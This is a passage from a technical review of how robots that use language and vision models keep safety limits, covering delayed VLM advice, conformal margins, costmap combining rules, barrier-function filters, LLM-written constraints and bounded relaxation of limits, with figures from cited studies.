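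*A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026) describes SceneLM, which maps a robot's surroundings and describes the objects in words. In a laboratory, it found 35 of the 44 objects on an inventory, and most of the nine it missed were small or thin. In an office, the main problems were duplicates and vague descriptions. For example, it mapped a server rack as several separate computers and called a leather armchair a "dark chair." It rarely invented an object outright.

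Whether a vague description matters depends on the instruction. A robot can steer around a leather armchair that its map describes only as a "dark chair", but that description may not match an instruction to keep away from the leather furniture.

### When the answer arrives late

A robot that plans five times a second makes ten plans while it waits two seconds for a VLM to interpret a picture. Someone walking in a straight line at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in that time, so an avoidance zone with a radius of 0.4 metres, centred on their position in the picture, would end 2.4 metres behind them.

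*RECAST* reduces this problem by finding the named objects again in each new picture while reusing the VLM's scores. According to the paper, this updates the objects' locations but not their meanings.

The team tested this by building a version that used only the older picture and retraining its decoder to match. They also moved the veto onto the older map.

| 85 simulated episodes | Success | Collisions |
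|---|---|---|
| Older and current pictures | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Older picture only | 65.9% | 32.9% |

That is ten fewer successes and nine more episodes with a collision. Either difference could be due to chance in a sample of this size, though both are in the expected direction. The experiment also changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how many of the extra collisions came from a veto based on an old picture and how many from worse candidate paths.

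As with VoxPoser's stored programs, refreshing positions can't add an object that the model never named. If someone puts a glass bottle on the path after the VLM processes an image, the bottle may get no hole until the VLM's next answer arrives. The current picture also doesn't show where a moving person will be by the end of a candidate path. The team plans to add predictions of how obstacles move.

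CATNAV can keep an old list for much longer because it reuses stored answers in similar places. A bottle left in a familiar corridor may not change the picture enough to trigger a new query. If none of the stored lists includes "bottle", the vision model won't look for one, however many new pictures the robot takes.

### Using old advice without obeying it

*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies delay in a delivery robot on pavements. The robot's planner proposes several paths, and a VLM picks one after seeing them drawn on the camera image. By the time the answer arrives, the robot has moved and the planner has proposed new paths.

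Their solution compares each new candidate with the VLM's earlier choice, after correcting for the robot's own movement:

score = planner's score + λ × e^(−age / T) × similarity to the VLM's choice

Here λ sets the weight given to the VLM's scores, and T, usually 3 to 5 seconds, sets how quickly that weight decays. With T = 4, a score that is three seconds old has 47% of its original weight, and one that is eight seconds old has 14%. A second version, also tested, mixes probabilities instead of scores and limits how far the VLM can move the robot from what the planner alone would choose.

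A person followed the robot on five routes and took over when it was about to leave the pavement, hit something or do anything else unsafe.

| Method | Takeovers per 100 m |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | 3.49 |
| Follow the VLM's last choice until the next answer | 8.15 |
| Combined scores | 1.31 |
| Combined probabilities | 0.87 |

Following old advice directly was more than twice as bad as having no advice, but combining old advice with fresh candidates was much better than either. Peng and colleagues argue that any choice the VLM makes is "safe by construction" because the planner has already checked the candidates for collisions. This claim seems too strong, since the planner alone needed a takeover about every 29 metres.

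In simulation, the method that combines scores succeeded more than 80% of the time even with a five-second delay, while following old choices directly almost never worked once the delay reached four seconds. But the simulated VLM always picked the best candidate, so the test doesn't measure how either method performs when the advice is wrong as well as late.

Fading a cost with age makes sense for advice such as "take the left-hand path", which becomes less useful as the robot moves, but it would work poorly for a warning such as "avoid the glass". If the robot lost its internet connection, the penalty around the glass would fade, and the planner would gradually treat the glass as safe to touch even though it hadn't moved. It would be safer to keep the penalty at full strength and widen the zone as the glass's last known position gets older, at least until the robot has looked again.

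### Leaving room for doubt

A planner can also use a wider margin when a label is uncertain. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses measured errors to identify which answers remain possible.

In one study, a robot has to reach a goal while keeping a set distance from each type of object, such as 1 metre from trees and 3 metres from cars. Its map stores a probability for every label in every cell. These probabilities can be badly wrong, so the researchers first test the mapping software in places where they know the true labels.

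For each test place, the software finds the cell where the map gave the true label its lowest probability. The error score for that place is 1 minus this probability. With 19 test rooms and a target of 90%, the method uses the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the software keeps every label in a new room with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. The planner then uses the largest distance that any of the remaining labels requires.

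Here is an invented example for a table, where the robot must stay 15 cm from a glass and 2 cm from a plastic tumbler:

| | Probability of glass | Probability of tumbler | Labels kept | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First object | 0.20 | 0.75 | Glass, tumbler | 15 cm |
| Second object | 0.05 | 0.90 | Tumbler | 2 cm |

The planner stays 15 cm from the first object, because it might be a glass, and treats that distance as a hard constraint. If it used only the most likely label for each object, it would pass 2 cm from both.

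Allowing for uncertain labels can block paths that the robot could otherwise use. For example, a robot modeled as a point might have to pass through a 25 cm gap between two tumblers. If both labels are certain, the required clearance takes up 4 cm of the gap. If one tumbler might be a glass, the clearance takes up 17 cm, and the robot still fits. If both might be glasses, the required clearance is 30 cm, so the robot can't pass.

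When no path to the goal remains, the robot explores while keeping the same distances from objects, because better views may rule out some labels. A view from another angle might lower the probability of "glass" to 0.10 and reopen the gap. If it doesn't, the robot may never get through, even though both objects are plastic.

Stricter targets close more gaps. With 19 test rooms, a target of 95% means using the largest error score instead of the second largest, so the software keeps more labels. A target of 99% needs at least 99 test rooms. A single badly labelled cell also determines the score for a whole room. If many rooms contain a cell where the true label had a probability of only 0.02, the software has to keep every label above that level and treat almost anything on the table as a possible glass.

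Sundarsingh and colleagues report that their planner completed more missions than planners that treated the map as correct or relied on the mapping software's own confidence. This is plausible, since the robot can often take a detour or a second look and still finish the mission. But their guarantee applies only to a fixed list of labels and to places like those used for testing. If a user types a new word, the developers would need to test the software on that word before the guarantee could cover it.

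Similar methods can put a margin around an object's position. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025), a standard version needed intervals 102 pixels wide to cover the true value 90% of the time. A version that adapts the interval to each detection, using details such as the object's size and its distance from the edge of the image, needed 51 pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels and an object one metre away, those widths correspond to about 17 cm and 8.5 cm. On a crowded table, the wider margin could leave the arm without a path. The tests used general photographs and driving scenes, so the right margins for a kitchen could be quite different.

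Sundarsingh and colleagues' method assumes that objects don't move and that the sensor returns a measurement for each one within range. If the sensor returns no measurement for an object, the object's cells look like free space and the guarantee doesn't cover it. This could happen with a glass that the depth camera sees through, and the planner would then add no margin around it.

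## How can safety limits be kept out of reach of language?

Designs for protecting a safety limit differ in whether a language model's output can permit a motion that was previously forbidden. If it can, the designer has to trust the model with that limit. Otherwise, a bad output can at worst make that limit stricter than necessary. On the same robot, the model might be unable to permit collisions with walls but able to permit carrying water over a laptop.

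### Combining geometric and semantic costs

Suppose a laser scanner has given a cell a cost of 100, and the planner must not enter any cell that costs 90 or more. The user then says "you can drive through the curtain", and a language model gives the cell a discount. The result depends on how the software combines the two layers (the numbers are invented):

| Rule | Calculation | Result | May the robot enter? |
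|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100 − 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 100 × 0.4 | 40 | Yes |
| Maximum | The larger of 100 and 40 | 100 | No |
| Fixed forbidden mask | The planner rejects the cell before it compares costs | None | No |

Under the maximum rule, language can only add caution. A semantic cost of 40 has no effect here, but one of 150 would raise the total.

The maximum rule protects prohibitions better than it protects soft costs. Suppose the planner has no cutoff, the direct route has a cost of 100 and a detour has a cost of 60. The robot takes the detour. If the language model raises the detour's cost to 120 because of a rug, the robot takes the direct route, even though its cost is still 100.

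Nav2's *Obstacle Layer Parameters* lists three ways to combine layers. The default takes the maximum cost in each cell. The second also takes the maximum but leaves unknown cells unknown. The third, "overwrite", replaces the values from earlier layers wherever the new layer has a value. If a semantic layer overwrote the laser's layer, a cost of 15 for "floor" would replace a cost of 254 for an obstacle in the same cell.

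Nav2's *costmap_layer.cpp* also contains a function that adds layers and caps every sum at 252. According to Nav2's *cost_values.hpp*, 252 is the highest cost for a cell that isn't an obstacle, and 254 is lethal. So if one layer marks a cell as 254 and another adds 0, the function writes 252, and the cell is no longer lethal. The settings don't offer addition, and an unrecognised setting falls back to taking the maximum, but a developer who writes a new layer could still call the function.

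The maximum rule also needs a geometric layer whose costs it can preserve. In the SAM3 demonstration, which runs without the laser and depth layers, the typed prompts are the only source of obstacles. If somebody deleted "person, dog, or cat" from the list, no other layer would mark a person.

### Filtering the final command

A safety filter sits between the planner and the motors. It changes each proposed command as little as possible while keeping the robot inside an allowed set of positions. The filter doesn't use the planner's costs, so a more attractive goal can't override the safety limits.

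Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which measures the robot's margin. It is positive inside the allowed set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter accepts a command only if:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. Suppose a gripper must not pass x = 0.5 metres, so h = 0.5 − x. Moving forward at speed u reduces h at the same rate, so the condition becomes u ≤ α(0.5 − x). With α = 1 per second and a planner that keeps asking for 0.2 metres per second, the filter gives these results:

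| Gripper's position | Highest allowed speed | Speed sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm before the limit | 0.40 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 10 cm before the limit | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| At the limit | 0 | 0 |
| 5 cm past the limit | −0.05 m/s | −0.05 m/s |

When a soft penalty guarded the same limit, raising the weight on "near the laptop" to 50 moved the gripper 40 cm past the limit. With the filter, a larger weight could only change the speed that the planner requests. The last row shows that if the limit moves, for example because a person steps closer, the filter can make the gripper back away. A hard constraint on position might have left the planner with no solution.

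A filter needs only a proposed command, so developers can also put one around an end-to-end policy that has no cost function. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work that did this with a purely geometric filter.

A filter therefore stops a phrase from outweighing a limit or shrinking its penalty, but if a language model decides which objects are protected, a phrase can still remove an object from that group.

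### A filter for spills and fires

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a filter that can prevent a robot arm from carrying a cup of water over a laptop. A person steers the arm remotely, or a trained policy controls it.

The system first maps the scene from 50 to 200 colour and depth images. It then queries GPT-4o about each object and each of 12 spatial relationships. For example, a query might be whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above the laptop. The system repeats each query and takes the majority answer. If the answer is yes, the software fits smooth shapes around the laptop and the space above it, and the filter keeps the gripper out of them. If the robot is holding a dry sponge instead, the space above the laptop stays open.

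GPT-4o also decides whether the robot should be cautious near an object and whether it may rotate what it holds. In one demonstration, the cautious setting cut the permitted approach rate to a quarter at any given margin. Brunke and colleagues made the rotation limit a soft cost because a hard constraint would more often leave the filter with no solution. The operator's command could therefore outweigh the requirement to keep a cup upright, but not the rule against moving above a laptop.

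The filter ran 45 times a second. The team tested eight combinations of scene and held object, with five trajectories each, and measured how much of the time the arm broke any constraint. Three of the combinations were:

| Scene and held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
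| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |

The semantic filter had no violations in the other five combinations either. It also didn't slow users down. When they moved bottles by remote control in a study, they completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

This is strong evidence that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but weaker evidence of safety, because the table counts only violations of the constraints that GPT-4o wrote. If GPT-4o had not written a constraint for the laptop, water above the laptop would not have counted as a violation.

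The team tested GPT-4o's answers separately on more than 50 known constraints. When they asked one question at a time, it found 99% of the constraints, and 60% of those it proposed were correct. When they asked for all the constraints at once, the figures fell to 78% and 29%. The team had adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on a validation set, so GPT-4o may miss more constraints in a new kitchen. The many unnecessary constraints would make the robot take detours, which is usually better than missing a necessary constraint.

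Separate constraints prevent the arm from hitting itself or the mapped objects. GPT-4o's output can make the arm approach an object more slowly, but it cannot remove these constraints. It can, however, remove the constraint on carrying water. If the software labeled the cup a "dry sponge", the filter would let the robot carry it over the laptop.

### When the model writes the whole allowed set

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that uses a VLM to list safe and unsafe regions from a mobile robot's camera images. For example, it might list "on the floor" as safe and "around the wet floor sign" as unsafe, without the user having to mention the sign. The software then removes the unsafe regions from the safe ones and passes the result to a barrier filter.

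In half of 60 simulated trials, the task sent the robot somewhere it shouldn't go, such as through a line of traffic cones. CORE prevented this in 28 of those 30 trials and completed 29 of the 30 harmless tasks. A filter that only avoided physical obstacles prevented none of the unsafe motions. When a language model wrote the rules in advance, without seeing the surroundings, the robot avoided only 5 of the 30 unsafe motions.

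None of CORE's failures came from the filter. In one hospital trial, the VLM listed a bin and a table as obstacles and the floor as safe, but missed a clearly visible wet floor sign. The filter then correctly kept the robot inside a set that included the wet floor. On a real robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, and again none of the four failures came from the filter. In one of those failures, the VLM was too conservative and blocked a safe route.

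Later answers from the VLM can also reopen an area that earlier answers closed. CORE's map counts the safe and unsafe observations of each cell and allows the cell when at least half are safe. A cell with nine safe and ten unsafe observations is forbidden, but two more safe ones open it. The robot can therefore correct a mistaken warning, but a run of mistaken answers can also cancel a correct warning.

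Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of journeys will be safe. They assume that the robot gets three looks at a hazard before reaching it, and that each look has at least about a 75% chance of detecting it. The 90% figure would seem cautious if misses were independent, because all three looks would then miss a hazard in about 1.6% of cases. But a VLM that misses a sign once may well miss it again from slightly closer. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that this part of the calculation is not conservative. If the VLM missed hazards on every look in a quarter of settings, the guarantee would fall to 75%.

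Changing how the rules reach the filter doesn't remove this problem. *Don't Do That!* (2025) has a language model turn a ban into a Python function that returns true or false, and reports full compliance and better results than VoxPoser. The planner can't outweigh such a function, even when the function is wrong. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) keeps reusable rules in a library outside the planner, but a model still selects which rules apply and could leave out the one that matters. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a trained filter takes the instruction as a list of numbers, so there is no written rule for an engineer to check.

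### Letting language only add limits

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, let a user add limits to a mobile robot without letting language remove the geometric ones. Their filter calculates two margins and keeps the smaller:

margin = min(semantic margin, geometric margin)

If the geometric margin is 0.2 metres, a semantic margin of 5 leaves the result at 0.2, and a semantic margin of −0.1 makes the position forbidden. This is the maximum rule applied to margins instead of costs, and it passes the test for every obstacle that the laser scanner detects.

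GPT-4o fills in a short form for each instruction, with an object, a distance and speed limits. In 60 attempts, it filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked the user for clarification the other eight. The filter simulates possible motions to check whether the robot can stay within every limit, and replaces the planner's command if the margin gets too small. It simulates only a short way ahead and relies on random sampling, so it has no formal guarantee, although the robot can usually brake in time.

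In simulation, the team ran five trials per instruction. The table shows how often the robot obeyed the instruction and how often it also reached its goal without breaking any other limit.

| Type of instruction | Obeyed | Obeyed and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Don't go under something | 100% | 92% |
| Keep away from something | 100% | 80% |
| Move slowly near something | 93% | 90% |
| General warning, such as "be extra careful near stairs" | 100% | 60% |

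With the general warnings, the robot ran out of time in four of ten trials. In two of these, the vision software had marked too large an area as forbidden. In the other two, the filter kept overriding the planner even though a route existed.

Taking the minimum protects a limit from new phrases only while that limit is included in the calculation. Feng and colleagues cap the number of active instructions, so a new instruction could displace an old one, depending on how the software handles a full list.

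### Checking a plan against a formula

Some instructions also restrict the order of events. Quartey, Rosen and colleagues present LIMP in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*. LIMP translates instructions into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, eventually, or until something else happens.

For example, "avoid the vase and fetch a cup from the kitchen" could produce either of these conditions (both are illustrations):

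- always: not near the vase
- not near the vase until in the kitchen

The software converts the formula into a diagram of the steps that would satisfy it, then plans a motion for each step. It treats the places to avoid as obstacles, so avoiding the vase becomes a hard constraint. Any complete plan therefore satisfies the formula, provided the map is right and the robot follows the plan.

That doesn't check whether the formula matches what the user meant. Under the "until" condition, the robot could pass right beside the vase on its way back from the kitchen, and the plan would still satisfy the formula. LIMP therefore uses fixed code to translate the steps back into English and asks the user to confirm or correct them.

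LIMP also does not check the labels against the world. If the detector mistakes an umbrella stand for a vase that the robot must avoid, LIMP will produce a provably correct plan for avoiding the umbrella stand. Users can inspect a 3D map of the labels, but Quartey and colleagues left interactive correction to other work. They also assume that nothing moves between mapping and execution.

The tests of LIMP covered 150 instructions in five real places and did not use the human check. On the 39 instructions that combined spatial descriptions with rules about order, LIMP produced a successful plan for 79%, compared with 38% for each of two other systems, including Code as Policies. The order of its steps matched the user's intention in 92% of these cases, so some plans failed for other reasons. On indirect requests, such as when a user mentions liking fruit and asks for something suitable to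 be put on a sofa, LIMP scored 76%, compared with 96% for another system.

### Limits that need no labels

Limits on speed, force and separation can work without identifying anything. A program that runs after the planner can reduce any speed above 0.5 metres per second to 0.5, regardless of the instruction or what the camera shows. The 25-newton grip limit in *Objectives as Policies* works the same way.

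A separation limit can use distance measurements alone. Suppose a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second needs 0.2 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. In that half second, a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 70 cm and the robot about 18 cm, so the robot has to trigger a stop when they are 88 cm apart. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes just as hard, 56 cm is enough. The calculation treats everything that approaches as a possible person, so a wrong label can't shorten the distance.

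Nav2 supports limits like these. Its *costmap 2d* page lists a filter that makes chosen zones impassable and another that enforces speed limits in chosen regions. Nav2 also has a collision monitor, a separate program that can slow or stop the robot when its sensors detect something too close. The documentation mentions a service that switches this monitor on and off. If a developer gave a language model access to that service, the monitor would no longer be independent of the model.

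Limits can also lose their independence when they differ by type of person. In *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (2025), robots must keep their distance from non-technical staff but only have to slow down near technical staff. If the software mistook a visitor for a technician, the robot could come much closer.

A limit that needs no labels is also the same for every object. A grip of 25 newtons might be harmless to a wrist but crush a thin glass, and a slow robot can still pour water into a laptop. These limits work best underneath the semantic ones, where they reduce the harm from a wrong label.

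### When a fixed limit stops the robot working

A robot that can never relax a limit often can't do its job. The planner that forbade all contact in the *IMPACT* tests failed in most trials. *RECAST*'s veto stopped the robot when a person blocked the pavement and the grass was off limits. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which roboticists call freezing. In CORE, noise in the depth camera sometimes created false obstacles that kept the robot from finishing harmless tasks.

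Stopping isn't always safe either. A delivery robot that freezes on a narrow pavement can force a wheelchair user into the road. If a robot stops often, people may also switch off its safety system.

These are good reasons to let some limits change, but they don't apply equally to all limits. For example, a robot reaching into a crowded cupboard needs permission to nudge a plastic bottle, but rarely to press harder on someone's hand.

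### Relaxing a limit within bounds

A designer can instead name the limits that may change, fix how far a language model may change each one, and require a person's approval for anything beyond that. Here is an invented example for a household robot:

| Limit | Normal setting | Language model may | A person may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from furniture | 10 cm | Reduce it to 3 cm | Light contact |
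| Driving on grass | Forbidden | Change nothing | One crossing |
| Top speed | 0.5 m/s | Lower it | Nothing more |
| Distance from people | 50 cm | Increase it | Nothing more |

If the user says "squeeze past the sofa" and the language model outputs a distance of 0, ordinary code raises it to 3 cm. If the pavement is blocked, the robot stops and asks whether it may cross the grass. The permission should apply only to that crossing.

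Fixed code should also write the question the robot asks when it needs a person's approval, as it does in LIMP. A language model might ask "shall I continue?" without mentioning that continuing means driving across a flower bed. Even a clear question doesn't help if the robot asks so often that people approve without looking.

The table still depends on labels. If the vision software mislabels a seated person as an armchair, the robot may pass 3 cm away. The limit for people therefore needs a check that doesn't use the label, such as keeping 50 cm from anything warm or moving. That check would sometimes stop the robot beside a radiator, which is less serious than passing too close to a person.

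There seems to be no published robot test of this whole arrangement, although several systems test parts of it. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), a language model can choose an object and set a few bounded values, but it can't specify a pose or a path. Separate software rejects unsupported commands and checks every motion for collisions. The paper reports that a real robot poured more reliably with this system than with a scripted policy or an unrestricted language model. However, the bounds apply to the robot's skills, not to relaxing a safety limit.

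In *INPROVF* (2025), a language model proposes new skills when a robot's original plan no longer works, and a solver checks them against fixed constraints. In one example, the solver rejected a skill that would have put the robot's base in the same region as a cone, and the software sent the reason back to the language model. The model could propose other skills, but it couldn't remove the constraint.

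NavPatch comes closest to giving its VLM a bounded permission, because the VLM can clear obstacles that the sensors reported but not those in the stored map of the building. Many of the VLM's corrections were false, so this limit protects the stored walls much better than it protects a person or a box that arrived after the building was mapped.

A language model could also set the bounds. In *Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (2025), which is about optimisation problems rather than robots, a model rates the importance of each constraint and suggests how far to relax it. This can save an expert a lot of work when a bad answer only wastes computing time. On a robot, the same method would let a phrase widen the range meant to limit that phrase's effect.
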